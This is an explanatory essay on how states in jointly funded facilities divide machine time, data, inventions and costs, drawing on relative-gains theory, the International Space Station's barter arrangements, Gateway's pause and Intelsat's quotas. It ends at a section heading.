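# How members of a jointly funded facility divide its use and its output

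## What members divide and how they compare shares

A jointly funded facility is one that several states build and run together, usually because one state alone could not afford it or could not use it fully. The founding agreement sets what each member pays. That agreement, or rules made under it, must also settle who may use the facility, for how long, and who keeps its output. Each government knows what it pays and can see what its partners get, and eventually a finance ministry or parliamentary committee will ask it to justify the difference.

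States divide the use of jointly funded facilities in several ways. The partners in the International Space Station cover many of their shared costs with hardware and services, and hold fixed shares of the laboratories' use. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, set each member's ownership share according to the traffic it sent. Europe's shared X-ray and neutron sources, large machines for studying the structure of matter, allocate most of their time by expert ranking, then adjust for countries that get far more or less than they pay for. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, divides time on its machines largely according to who funded them. A joint AI project, in which states pool money for processors and train models on them, would need one agreement with rules for dividing computing time, the finished models and any income.

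### Hours, data, inventions and revenue

Members usually divide four things: machine time (the hours or days when one user has the equipment), data (the measurements the work produces), inventions (including patents, designs and know-how), and revenue (payments from outside customers).

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others. An hour on a telescope is rival, and so is a euro of revenue. A data set is non-rival because ten members can each have a full copy. The knowledge behind an invention, such as how to make a new alloy, is also non-rival, but an exclusive licence to sell the alloy is rival because only one company can hold it.

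When an output is rival, meaning that one member's use leaves less for the others, any gain for one member comes out of another's share. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post by a teacher of international relations, gives the example of two states dividing a dollar, where no change in the division can make both better off. The post extends the point to every good important enough to fight over, and treats the goodwill or trade that may follow an agreement as a separate dividend. This describes machine hours well but data poorly, because a copy for one member takes nothing from the others. Members can still be rivals over when they receive the data, since if one gets it six months before the rest, only that member has the head start.

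### Contribution share, entitlement, use share and return ratio

Suppose members A, B and C run a machine that costs €100 million and operates for 5,000 hours a year. A pays €60 million, B €30 million and C €10 million, so their *contribution shares* are 60%, 30% and 10%. They have agreed to divide the hours in the same proportion, so their *entitlements* are 3,000, 1,500 and 500 hours.

Over the year, A's scientists use 2,700 hours, B's use 1,800 and C's use 500, so the *use shares* are 54%, 36% and 10%. Dividing each member's use share by its contribution share gives its *return ratio*, which is 0.9 for A, 1.2 for B and 1.0 for C. At €20,000 an hour, A has paid €6 million for 300 hours that went to B's scientists.

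Whether A has a grievance depends on why it fell 300 hours short. If its scientists never applied for the time, A is responsible for the shortfall. If they applied and a committee turned them down, A will want to know why. The ratio is the same in both cases, so it can reveal a shortfall but not explain it. Members must also agree on the value of each contribution to calculate the ratio, which is easy when everyone pays cash but contentious when C contributes a detector built in its own workshops.

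For non-rival outputs, the ratio is misleading in a different way. If all three members receive the full data set, C gets 100% of the data for 10% of the cost, a return ratio of 10, while A's ratio is about 1.7. C looks like a free rider, even though its access doesn't reduce the data available to the others.

### Five rules of division

Most sharing formulas combine a few basic rules. The table applies each rule to the same three members. The shares under use, merit and need are invented to show the kind of result each can give.

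| Rule | Use shares of A, B and C | Return ratios of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.56, 1.11, 3.33 |
| In proportion to contribution | 60%, 30%, 10% | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| In proportion to use, with bills to match | 54%, 36%, 10% | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| By merit | 50%, 45%, 5% | 0.83, 1.5, 0.5 |
| By need | 20%, 30%, 50% | 0.33, 1.0, 5.0 |

Equal shares are simple to run and suit states that want to meet as equals. But A can object that it pays six times what C pays for the same hours. If the rule stands, A has good reason to cut its payment to C's level, which would leave the members with a smaller machine.

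Dividing hours by contribution removes that complaint, but C can then object that its 500 hours may be too few for a serious research programme. C can also argue that its scientists' ideas are no worse because it has less money.

When a facility charges by use, members take the time they want and are billed afterwards, so each member's share of the cost always equals its share of the use, a ratio of 1. But someone has to pay for the machine before anyone has used it. Bills can also exceed budgets: B's scientists used more time than planned, so B owes €36 million instead of the €30 million it had budgeted.

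Under merit review, experts rank the proposals and the best get the time, regardless of who paid. This is probably the best rule for the science. C objects that it is helping to finance B's laboratories, which win because they are already strong, partly as a result of having won before. Allocation by need instead favours members with no comparable machine at home. A then pays 60% of the cost for 20% of the hours, and every member has an incentive to describe its own equipment as inadequate.

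The nearest evidence on which of these complaints voters would support comes from surveys about trade. In *Fair Play?*, Brutger and Rathbun (2020) found that Americans think it fairest when concessions and benefits are equal, especially when the equal benefits match productivity. Respondents reacted particularly badly to outcomes that left the United States relatively worse off, but felt no similar injustice when it came out ahead. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2021) varied which countries gained and lost from a trade policy, and found that Americans chose what was best for Americans over what produced the largest total gain. This bias may not carry over to shared facilities, because both studies cover a single country and a neutron source is much less visible to voters than imported cars. If it does, a member will protest a return ratio of 0.9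 but see nothing to correct in a ratio of 1.2.

### Relative gains and Grieco's formula

A return ratio compares what a member gets with what it pays. A member may also compare what it gets with what its partners get, which scholars of international relations call a concern for relative gains. The idea belongs to realism, a school that starts from the fact that no authority above states enforces promises or protects the weak. In this view, a partner that gains more now may later become a rival and use that advantage. Liberal institutionalists accept the same starting point but assume that states care mainly about their own gains, and they expect international institutions to make cooperation workable.

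The standard realist statement is that of Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. A state, on this view, will refuse to join an arrangement, leave it or cut back its commitment if it expects its partners to gain more, even when its own gain would be large. Grieco also put the idea into a formula, which in simplified notation reads:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. U is the value the state places on the whole arrangement. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even among allies.

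He did not spell out how the formula connects to the decision to join. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, supplied the natural reading, that a state joins if U is above zero and stays out if U is below it. Take two members who divide a benefit of 100 units, with 60 going to the larger and 40 to the smaller. For the smaller member:

U = 40 − k(60 − 40) = 40 − 20k

If k is 1, U is 20 and the member joins; if k is 3, U is −20 and it stays out. The turning point is k = 2. With a split of 55 to 45, U becomes 45 − 10k and the turning point rises to 4.5, so moving five units out of a hundred to the smaller member more than doubles the sensitivity at which it will still take part. In general, the turning point is V divided by (W − V). It drops quickly as the split becomes more uneven, to 0.75 at 70/30 and about 0.13 at 90/10.

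The same arithmetic explains why the larger member may resist losing those five units. Its U is 60 + 20k before the shift and 55 + 10k after it. If k is 1, U falls from 80 to 65, so a transfer of five units feels like a loss of fifteen.

One of Lieshout's two objections was that the formula is milder than the claim it is meant to express. In his example, a state gains 25 units, its partner gains 60, and k is 0.7. Under Grieco's verbal rule, the state should refuse because its partner gains far more. Under the formula, U is 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25), or 0.5, which is positive, so the state joins.

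The other objection, which matters more for facilities, is that Grieco left out the status quo, meaning what happens to the state if it does not join. For the smaller member in the earlier example, with k at 3, the 60/40 split is worth −20. If its refusal ends the project, neither side gains anything, U is zero, and it does better to refuse. But if the larger partner would build a smaller machine alone and gain 30, staying out gives the smaller member 0 − 3 × 30, or −90, and it does better to join on terms it dislikes. A member's bargaining power over its share therefore depends a good deal on whether the others can build without it.

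### When the gap matters

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but argued that the effect weakens with more than two competitors. Grieco's formula gives a rough idea of why, although the arithmetic below is a simplification and not Snidal's own model. Suppose two members split a benefit 60 to 40 while a third rival stays outside and gains nothing. The member with the smaller share gains 20 less than its partner but 40 more than the outsider. Its two rivals gain 30 on average, and measured against that average its U is 40 + 10k, so the deal becomes more attractive to it the more it cares about position.

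This depends on the member worrying about the outsider as much as about its partner. Snidal allowed that relative gains may still shape who cooperates with whom when a few states are central. Many facilities fit that description. If two members together pay 80% of the budget, their relationship is close to the two-state case, however many other members there are.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated the matter in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and Snidal replied with a further proof that did not depend on them. Even if Snidal is right, adding members can make cooperation harder to sustain. *A Theory of International Co-operation* contains a formal proof that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement, though "small" may mean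 fewer than three or more than 200, depending on the problem. Lieshout also thought that small groups cooperate more easily, because their members notice when somebody fails to deliver. A larger membership may reduce the rivalry between any two members but also make it easier for one of them to pay late.

The two schools had been disagreeing about what states want, and observation cannot settle a dispute between assumptions. Robert Powell's reply, *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), used a simple game-theoretic model to trace concern about relative gains to the constraints that states face. A state that cares only about its own welfare will still worry about a partner's larger gain if the partner can use that gain against it, above all by force. The worry fades if the partner cannot. In Grieco's formula, this means that k depends on circumstances, which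 a negotiator can ask about.

Grieco thought Powell's model constructive but too narrow, because it ignored other sources of sensitivity. He had listed five conditions that raise k:

- the partner is a long-term adversary and not a long-term ally;
- the issue concerns security and not economics;
- the state's relative power has been declining;
- it is easy to turn gains in the field into new capabilities in the same field;
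- it is easy to carry those capabilities, and the influence that comes with them, into other fields.

Time on a neutron source, shared among allies for basic research, meets few of these conditions, while a powerful AI model shared among wary partners could meet most of them. Research on public opinion gives some support to the condition about decline. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022), using parallel surveys in China and the United States, argue that citizens of a declining power are more critical of economic cooperation than citizens of a rising one because they worry about unequal gains.

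So far, the worried member has been the one with the smaller share. Tucker (1991), in *Partners and rivals*, studied the opposite case, in which a stronger partner in an advanced technology project fears that the weaker one will catch up. If the two begin with capabilities of 90 and 10, and the project adds 60 to the first and 40 to the second, they end at 150 and 50. Both can correctly say that they have lost ground, the weaker because the difference between them has grown from 80 to 100, and the stronger because it was nine times as capable and is now only three times as capable.

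Tucker concluded that the weaker partner must compensate the stronger for its lost position, through the terms of the bargain or a side payment. He also expected the stronger partner to gain most when the difference in capability is moderate, because a very weak partner brings little to the project and a near-equal one is too dangerous a competitor. He compared only two Franco-German military aircraft projects, which is weak evidence for a general rule. Still, his work suggests that the largest contributor may think a small one is getting too much even when it receives exactly what it paid for.

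### Two tests for a sharing formula

A member can judge a formula by whether every member's return ratio is near 1 and by how large the gap is between what the members receive, measured in percentage points of the total. The members should agree beforehand on what counts as "near" and "large". Otherwise, A may consider its return ratio of 0.9 a breach of the agreement while B considers it normal yearly variation.

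A split in proportion to contribution passes the first test. If two members pay 60% and 40% and use 60% and 40%, both ratios are 1.0. But their shares differ by 20 points, and by Grieco's formula the smaller member would prefer no facility if its k is above 2. Subtracting costs doesn't change the result in this example. If the facility costs 100 and is worth 200, the larger member pays 60 and receives 120, and the smaller pays 40 and receives 80, so their net gains are again 60 and 40.

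Equal use eliminates the gap in hours but fails the first test, because the ratios of use share to contribution share are 0.83 and 1.25. The member that paid more also gains less after costs, 40 compared with 60. For a rival output, no split fully passes both tests unless the members contribute equally, because the first test requires use shares to match contribution shares and the second requires use shares to be equal.

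The second test requires some judgement about which members are rivals. In the three-member example, A receives 50 points more than C, the widest gap, but C may never have thought of itself as A's rival. Lieshout argued that large differences in capability make states less sensitive to gaps in payoffs. If so, a 20-point gap between near-equals can do more damage than a 50-point gap between a large state and a small one.

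Non-rival outputs offer a partial solution. If the hours stay at 60/40 and both members get all the data, worth 50 units to each, the totals become 110 and 90. The gap is still 20 units, but the smaller member's turning point rises from 2 to 4.5, the same as under a 55/45 split of the hours, and the larger member keeps all its hours. This works only if both can make similar use of the data. If the larger member has more laboratories and gets 75 units of value from the data while the smaller gets 25, the totals are 135 and 65. Despite equal access, the gap then widens to 70 units and the smaller member's turning point falls to about 0.9.

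## Valuing contributions in kind: the International Space Station

The partners in the International Space Station mostly contributed hardware instead of cash, so they had to decide how much use of the station a partner should get for supplying a laboratory, a robotic arm or a set of solar panels. The five partners are the US space agency NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA), Japan, Canada and Russia. NASA negotiated a separate memorandum with each of the other four. NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding*, signed in January 1998, sets out ESA's rights and lists the other partners' shares.

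### How hardware becomes a right of use

The partners began with a list of equipment. NASA was to supply living quarters, laboratories, the supporting truss and solar panels producing 75 kilowatts on average. ESA and Japan would each supply a laboratory, and Canada the robotic arm that helps to assemble and maintain the station. Each partner paid to develop its own equipment and gave up any right to recover that cost from the others. They therefore did not have to price the whole station, but they still had to decide how much use of the station each item was worth. They did so by treating places to work separately from the services that support that work.

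A place is room for an experiment, either in a rack inside a laboratory or at a mounting point outside. ESA's laboratory, Columbus, relies on NASA's power and Canada's robotic arm. In return, ESA gives 46.7% of the laboratory's places to NASA and 2.3% to Canada, and keeps 51%. Japan does the same with its laboratory. NASA keeps 97.7% of the places in its own laboratories and gives 2.3% to Canada, which has no laboratory.

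The memorandum bases these percentages on the infrastructure that NASA and Canada supply and on NASA's work managing the programme, but shows no calculation. Europe and Japan each keep 51% of their own laboratory, although the two laboratories are quite different. The figure therefore looks more like a political settlement that leaves each with a majority share than an estimate of costs.

The partners divide power and crew time by another set of percentages, after setting aside what the station needs to keep running. The table covers every partner except Russia.

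| Partner | Places in Columbus | Places in Japan's laboratory | Places in NASA's laboratories | Power and crew time for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 46.7% | 46.7% | 97.7% | 76.6% |
| Japan | none | 51% | none | 12.8% |
| ESA | 51% | none | none | 8.3% |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

An experiment usually needs both a place and some crew time, and a partner's shares of the two can differ considerably. Suppose the NASA, ESA and Japanese laboratories each had ten places, and the crew had 100 hours a week for research. ESA would be entitled to 5.1 of the 30 places (17%) but only 8.3 hours, or about 1.6 hours per place. NASA would be entitled to 19.1 places and 76.6 hours, or about 4.0 hours per place. ESA's return ratio would be about twice as high if it were based on places rather than crew time.

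Partners can correct some of this by trading. ESA may use its hours in any laboratory, because hours are allocated to partners, not modules. Any partner may barter or sell part of its allocation and keep the proceeds. Each partner chooses its own experiments and submits a plan five years ahead. Approval is automatic if the plan stays within the partner's allocation and does not conflict with another partner's plan.

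Astronaut flights follow the same percentages. Under the plan for a crew of seven, Russia had three seats and the other partners shared four. ESA's 8.3% share of those four seats came to about a third of a seat, which the partners could provide by having a European aboard about a third of the time.

### Why Russia's segment stands apart

In 1984 the United States invited Europe, Japan and Canada to take part. Russia joined in 1993 with a segment that had its own living quarters, life support, propulsion and power supply, and that was to include laboratories. Because these laboratories did not depend on NASA's infrastructure in the way Columbus did, NASA had much less reason to claim places in them. Russia keeps all the places in its segment and, with some exceptions, all the power and other resources it supplies. It also pays the segment's running costs. While the station had a crew of three,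 NASA and Russia were each to start with half of the crew time left for research.

A rule that each side keeps what it brings avoids arguments over laboratory places, but it helps little with the services, such as fuel deliveries, that the two segments still needed from each other. A 1996 protocol listed what NASA and Russia would each provide so that neither would have to pay the other. According to *Space Station* (1999), a report by Congress's auditor, the US General Accounting Office, Russia had promised to deliver half of the propellant that the other partners' segment would need over ten years. NASA's analysis indicated that Russia would launch too few cargo vehicles to do so, and that a European vehicle would have to carry the rest. The protocol called for settling such a shortfall through more barter.

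### How the partners share running costs

Each partner maintains its own hardware and pays for its own experiments. Common costs cover things that serve everybody, such as control centres, joint planning, and the launch of crew, food, water and fuel. Outside the Russian segment, a partner's share of these costs equals its allotted share of power and crew time, so ESA owes 8.3%. If all partners use their full entitlements, each has a return ratio of 1.0 on running costs. A partner that leaves hours unused still owes the same amount.

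For 2004, NASA expected common ground costs of $305.3 million and estimated common supplies at about 66,000 kilograms a year. ESA's 8.3% share came to $25.3 million and 5,478 kilograms. NASA was willing to credit partners with about $22,000 for each kilogram of cargo they launched on its behalf. At that rate, ESA could cover its share of the ground costs by carrying another 1,149 kilograms.

The partners agreed to keep cash transfers to a minimum, so payment in kind was the normal method rather than a concession, whereas Intelsat's members settled in cash. A partner that wants to pay in goods or services needs NASA's agreement, and NASA must consult the others. ESA still owes any part of the bill it fails to cover. If a partner doesn't pay, the partners meet to decide what to do, and they may reduce its allocations. This threat is much more credible against a small partner than against NASA.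 The others could take away ESA's 8.3% and keep running the station, but if they cut NASA's hours they would still depend on its solar panels.

The shares changed when contributions changed. In 1988, NASA's share was 71.4%, Europe's 12.8% and Canada's 3.0%. Europe then reduced the size of its laboratory and asked for a smaller share of both use and costs, and its share fell to 8.3%. Canada's fell to 2.3% after it cut its contribution in 1994 and reclassified some of its hardware in 1998. NASA took over what both gave up, which raised its share to 76.6%. On the 2004 figures, the additional 5.2 points would add about $16 million a year to NASA's ground costs, and NASA would also have to launch about 3,400 more kilograms. A station official told GAO that NASA could see such a change as an opportunity, because it gained research time without contributing more hardware.

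### ESA's deals, from Columbus to Orion

ESA distinguishes barter from an ordinary contribution in kind. In a barter, each side gets something from the other that it would otherwise have to provide for itself. ESA's most important early barter was for the launch of Columbus, which it could not otherwise have put into orbit.

In October 1997, NASA and ESA signed a deal under which NASA would launch Columbus on the Space Shuttle in exchange for two connecting modules (Nodes 2 and 3), freezers, refrigerators, spare parts and help with software. In 2000, NASA wanted to change the nodes' specifications so that they would take over functions planned for a separate habitation module, and it offered to buy Node 3's American-made equipment. ESA considered the terms financially unbalanced but accepted them because it expected the equipment to cost NASA far more than NASA had estimated.

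NASA wanted further changes in 2002. This time it compensated ESA mainly by reducing the number of crew refrigerators ESA had to deliver, from nine flight units and a spare to a single test unit. The exchange still didn't quite balance, so ESA agreed to modify the Cupola, an observation module it was building under another barter, and NASA added ten lockers, ten sets of drawers and a credit towards astronaut training. NASA also dropped a financial claim left over from the Cupola deal, which now required ESA to deliver one unit instead of two in return for the same contribution from NASA.

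ESA owed for the launch of Columbus only once, but it owes a share of the station's common costs every year. It first paid this share with its Automated Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed cargo ship. In early 2013, NASA and ESA gave details of a successor arrangement, in which ESA would use cargo-ship hardware to build a service module that provides power and propulsion for NASA's Orion spacecraft. ESA would thus pay for the station with hardware used outside it, an option NASA had been willing to consider since at least 1999.

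*NASA-ESA Agreement on Orion Service Module is For Only One Unit*, published by the news outlet SpacePolicyOnline, reports that ESA had promised one module and some spares, and that NASA would receive the intellectual property American companies needed to build later ones. Orion could not fly without the module, yet ESA's member states had so far committed only 60% of the money. Bill Gerstenmaier, then head of human exploration at NASA, admitted that he was not entirely comfortable with the situation.

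In February 2021, ESA gave Airbus a €650 million contract for three more service modules, one of which would again offset station costs, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Chief Responds to Proposed NASA Budget Cuts*. The other two were to count toward astronaut seats on missions to the Moon.

By 2025, ESA needed a new way to compensate NASA without paying it in cash. That October it invited bids to deliver up to 5,000 kilograms of pressurised cargo to the station by 2028. No European company could realistically do this in time, so ESA had to open the call to American firms, and the most likely vehicle was Northrop Grumman's Cygnus. ESA would then have been paying an American company instead of NASA. It cancelled the call on 17 December.

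The replacement deal became public in January 2026. According to European Spaceflight's *ESA Strikes New Deal with NASA for Its CSOC Commitments*, ESA now has to provide less commercial transport, and NASA will accept flights by new European cargo vehicles as part of ESA's contribution. ESA had already planned these vehicles, and its members had agreed to fund demonstration flights to the station by two companies by mid-2029. They had also committed to buy four more flights if the demonstrations succeed, and these will probably count towards the deal as well. This arrangement is much closer to the original purpose of barter, but the vehicles are still in development, and any delay to them would also delay ESA's contribution.

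### Putting a price on a delivery

Suppose the common costs for a year are 1,000 units. ESA's share is 8.3%, so it owes 83. It delivers equipment that NASA agrees to credit at 90, which leaves a surplus of 7. The partners need a rule for that surplus. If they carry it forward and costs stay the same, ESA will owe 76 next year. If it lapses, ESA has covered 9.0% of the costs for 8.3% of the hours, a return ratio of 0.92.

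It is harder to explain why the credit should be 90. If ESA spent 70 on the equipment and NASA would have had to spend 110 to get the same thing elsewhere, any credit between 70 and 110 leaves both agencies better off than a cash payment would. Each gains 20 if the credit is 90, while a credit of 100 gives ESA a gain of 30 and NASA 10. The equipment is the same in both cases, so a dispute over the credit is about how to divide the benefit, although it will look like a technical argument about the equipment's value.

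NASA also has to consider how the delivery affects its budget. The next table leaves out payments by Japan and Canada and assumes that NASA first pays the whole 1,000.

| How ESA pays its bill | What NASA receives or saves | NASA's remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 83 | 917 |
| A delivery that replaces a planned purchase of 110 | 110 | 890 |
| A delivery that replaces a planned purchase of 30 | 30 | 970 |
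| A delivery that replaces nothing NASA planned to buy | 0 | 1,000 |

ESA's credit of 90 means it has paid in full in all three barter cases. In the third, NASA still needs as much money from Congress as if ESA had paid nothing.

GAO warned in 1999 that letting partners provide services instead of money might not reduce the funding NASA needed. Europe and Japan wanted to cover their ground costs by launching about 2,900 kilograms of NASA's cargo, for a credit of $64 million. But if the shuttle could have carried that cargo on flights NASA would make anyway, NASA's budget would not fall by $64 million. Station officials replied that moving cargo off the shuttle would leave room for other things, such as research equipment. That room would be useful, but it would not reduce the amount Congress had to appropriate.

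In 1998, NASA agreed to count a robotic "hand" for the station's arm as payment of common costs, although Canada was already developing the hand as part of its contribution. The credit covered 2 percentage points of Canada's 2.3 percent share of those costs for up to four years, equivalent to about $24 million in ground costs and 5,300 kilograms of supplies. NASA received nothing beyond what it already expected. Its officials defended the deal by arguing that Canada might otherwise have cut its contribution further, leaving NASA to develop the hand itself at a much higher price. Whether the credit was generous therefore depends on what Canada would have done without it, which no one can verify.

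GAO and NASA priced a shuttle flight differently, using two legitimate accounting methods. GAO used the average cost of $435 million, while NASA preferred the marginal cost, the $84 million that one additional flight would add to its spending. They were discussing the station's total operating cost, but the same choice affects barter. If the credit of $22,000 a kilogram was based on average cost, a rate based on marginal cost would have been about $4,200, and ESA would have had to carry nearly 6,000 kilograms instead of 1,149 to pay the same bill.

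### Who benefits from barter

Barter let ESA spend European taxpayers' money in Europe instead of sending it to the United States as cash payments to NASA. *No Exchange of Funds*, a 1999 article in ESA's bulletin by Veldhuyzen and Grifoni, estimated that the barters had brought European industry more than €300 million of additional work. Barter also let ESA fix the cost of shuttle launches years in advance, when NASA's future prices were uncertain. Veldhuyzen and Grifoni worked for ESA, and they acknowledged that nobody could draw up a final balance until the projects were complete.

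Some swaps also save money because each side is good at something different. ESA supplied the computer system for a Russian module and received docking equipment for its cargo ship. ESA says it would have spent considerably more developing the docking equipment than it spent on the computer system. The agencies don't need to set an exact price for a trade like this, as long as both can see that they are better off.

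The annual common costs start as a bill, so paying them in services requires putting a value on those services. NASA had a strong position in this. It determined the categories and amounts of the shared ground costs in consultation with its partners, set the credit for a kilogram of cargo, and had to approve any payment in services, although a joint board had to approve a ceiling on the total. ESA also traded with other partners, and only four of the eight barters it lists were with NASA (excluding a joint project that ESA does not count as a true barter). But those four included the launch of Columbus, and ESA had no alternative to NASA for settling its common costs.

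Partners could reduce disputes by agreeing on a pricing method before anyone offers a particular item. They could, for instance, credit a delivery at the cost the recipient avoids, or ask an outside valuer to set a figure. But the recipient knows its own budget best and has a reason to understate its savings, and a valuer will struggle to price a spacecraft module that has no market. Even so, a partner with 8.3% of the hours is probably better off negotiating a method once than arguing about lockers every few years.

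Barter also leaves an agency dependent on its partner to want the hardware it contributes and to provide the agreed service years later. This risk became clear to ESA in 2002, when NASA ended the X-38, a prototype crew return vehicle. ESA had contributed hardware, software and engineering, hoping that the project would lead to a barter on the finished vehicle.

### Gateway and the astronaut seats

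The same partners, without Russia, took this risk on a larger scale with Gateway, a small station that NASA planned to put in orbit around the Moon as part of its Artemis programme. ESA was to supply living quarters for the crew (I-Hab), a logistics and refuelling module (Lunar View) and a communications system (Lunar Link). Japan would contribute life support and batteries, and Canada a robotic arm (Canadarm3).

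As on the International Space Station, the partners in Gateway would contribute hardware instead of cash, but they would now receive part of their return as seats on NASA's spacecraft. ESA was to receive three seats on Artemis missions for its Gateway hardware and two of the service modules it had ordered in 2021. Moon Monday's *Ignition, not yet liftoff, of NASA’s ambitious Artemis Moonbase plan* explains that Canada and Japan had also traded their investments for seats.

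A seat on a flight is a weaker credit than a share of a laboratory. ESA built Columbus, keeps 51% of its places, and began to owe common costs only once the laboratory was working in orbit. With Gateway, ESA had to spend heavily on hardware years before NASA would fly ESA astronauts, and the flights were linked to a station that did not yet exist.

On 24 March 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced that the agency would pause Gateway indefinitely and focus on a base on the Moon's surface (The Planetary Society, *Ignition*, 2026). *After Gateway*, an opinion article in The Space Review, said that the partners learned of the decision when the public did, and valued their stranded hardware at up to $3–4 billion. Isaacman said that NASA could redirect equipment and partners' commitments to the surface, DW reported, but Moon Monday expected that only some of the investments would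 be usable there, with additional cost and delays.

ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, now had to renegotiate seats that ESA had earned on the old terms. In Space War's *Europe to negotiate with NASA on lunar missions*, he said he would ask NASA how ESA could use them for missions to the lunar surface. In June, NASA named the Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano to the crew of Artemis 3, which had become a test flight in Earth orbit. The Space Review's *Artemis 3 take shape* quotes Aschbacher calling this a "first step" in the negotiations. He suggested that Europe could earn places on missions to the surface by contributing a cargo lander, rovers or robotic systems. ESA may therefore have to contribute new hardware for opportunities that it thought it had already earned.

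The change also upset the division of seats within Europe. ESA's members had expected a German to fly first, then a French astronaut and later an Italian. Parmitano's experience as a test pilot moved Italy to the front, according to European Spaceflight's *Italy Skips Crew Allocation Queue Thanks to Astronaut’s Test Pilot Experience*. Only one astronaut can fill a seat, so when NASA chooses that astronaut, it also decides which of ESA's members benefits first.

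In June, ESA decided to continue work on I-Hab up to its last major design review and then see whether it could serve another purpose, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Details Next Steps for Agency’s Gateway Contributions*. It slowed work on Lunar View and began to study whether Lunar Link could join a planned European network of satellites around the Moon. In November, Canada was still considering what to do with its $1.68 billion stake in Gateway and Canadarm3, as Boucher (2026) reported in *NASA updates Moon Base CLPS program as Canada weighs Canadarm3’s future*.

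The Space Review article proposed that Europe, Japan, Canada and others build their own lunar installation and count the stranded hardware towards their founding contributions. This would give the partners some credit for what they had spent, but they would again have to agree on the relative value of different kinds of goods. ESA would presumably want credit for what I-Hab cost. A new partner such as India, which the proposal also includes, would have good reason to credit ESA only with what a module designed for orbit is worth on the lunar surface.

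ESA is meanwhile looking for more independence. *ESA to Redirect €260M From Existing Programmes to Fund New Exploration Projects* (Parsonson, 2026) reported on 5 December that the agency is asking its members to redirect €260 million from three exploration programmes in which American decisions had freed up money. The money would go to new priorities, including European crew transport and lunar exploration. Ministers are due to discuss the request in Rome on 15 December. Larger decisions on programmes and funding will wait for ESA's 2028 ministerial council. What NASA will give in place of the three Gateway seats is apparently still unsettled.

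## Matching ownership to use: Intelsat

Intelsat's members paid in cash, so they did not have to agree on the value of contributions in kind, such as a robotic arm or a cargo flight. Their difficulty was unequal use of the satellites. The United States sent a large part of the traffic, while dozens of members sent almost none. They therefore tied each member's share of the capital to its share of the traffic, and its votes to its share of the capital.

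As an owner, a member put up money for satellites and received part of the income. As a user, it paid a charge for the circuits it used. A government could fill both roles itself or appoint a telecommunications body to do so. The United States appointed the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company created under a 1962 law. COMSAT also managed the system in its early years.

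### Fixed quotas based on forecasts

The founders began with an interim agreement, signed in August 1964 and printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The agreement gave each member a quota, which set its share of an estimated $200 million in capital costs, its ownership of the satellites and its number of votes. When bids for contracts were equally good, COMSAT was to divide the work among members' countries roughly in proportion to their quotas.

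Negotiators derived the quotas from forecasts of international telephone traffic, and the United States received about 60%. According to Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which helped the United States because of its traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. But most domestic calls cannot have counted. In the *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), Canada's delegate recalled that including domestic traffic would have entitled the United States and Canada together to about 99% of the investment.

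Countries that joined later could take at most 17% in total, and existing members gave up quota in proportion to their shares. If later members took the full 17%, a founder with 10% would drop to about 8.3%. The United States would keep about half the votes (Hadshar gives a minimum of 50.5%), and with a majority it could win ordinary votes alone.

Decisions on fourteen matters of greater importance, such as budgets, charges and the choice of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 votes, so the United States needed some European support. For a few of these matters, the margin fell to 8.5 votes after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block a satellite or a launch indefinitely.

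The 17% limit on newcomers mainly protected the United States' majority on matters other than the fourteen. Hadshar credits the limit with guaranteeing an American veto, but on the fourteen matters the United States would have kept its veto until its quota fell to 43.75%, when the other members would have held 12.5 points more.

The forecasts were inaccurate. In 1969 the American delegate compared nine members' use in 1968 with the estimates behind their quotas. Seven had used more than expected, one by 210% and two by 90%. The other two had used 54% and 70% less. Britain's delegate spoke of "some fairly bitter experience" with quotas based on future use.

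### Why a mismatch turns prices into a dispute

Suppose that Intelsat collects total charges P in a year and has running costs of C. A member with a use share u pays uP. Intelsat spends C and returns the remaining P − C to its owners, so a member with an investment share s gets s(P − C) back. The member's net cost for the year is:

uP − s(P − C) = sC + (u − s)P

The first term is the member's part of the running costs. The second depends on the price level and is zero when u equals s. The table shows the net cost for a member that owns 10% of the system when C is 120.

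| Member's use share | Net cost if P is 200 | Net cost if P is 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | −3 |
| 10% | 12 | 12 |
| 15% | 22 | 27 |

If charges rise by half, the member with 10% of the use pays 10 more as a user and gets 10 more back as an owner, so it has no reason to argue over the price. The member that uses 15% wants lower charges, while the one that uses 5% wants higher ones and at P = 300 makes money from the others' traffic. The same formula applies if charges fail to cover costs and the owners make up the difference in proportion to their shares. The formula assumes that a higher price doesn't drive traffic away, which was reasonable only while members had few alternatives.

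Fixed quotas created mismatches of this kind. With P at 200 and C at 120, a member with a 5% quota whose share of use was 90% higher, at 9.5%, would have a net cost of 15, compared with 11.4 if it had owned 9.5% of the system. A member with a 10% quota that used 70% less than expected would receive a net payment of 2.

This may be fair to the heavy user, because P − C repays the owners' capital and gives them a return on it, and the light user's capital has helped to pay for circuits that others need. Britain made this argument in 1969 when it asked Intelsat to keep the return close to the existing 14%. But a heavy user will suspect that 14% is too much and a light user that it is too little, though both have less at stake the closer their ownership shares are to their shares of use.

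### What counts as use

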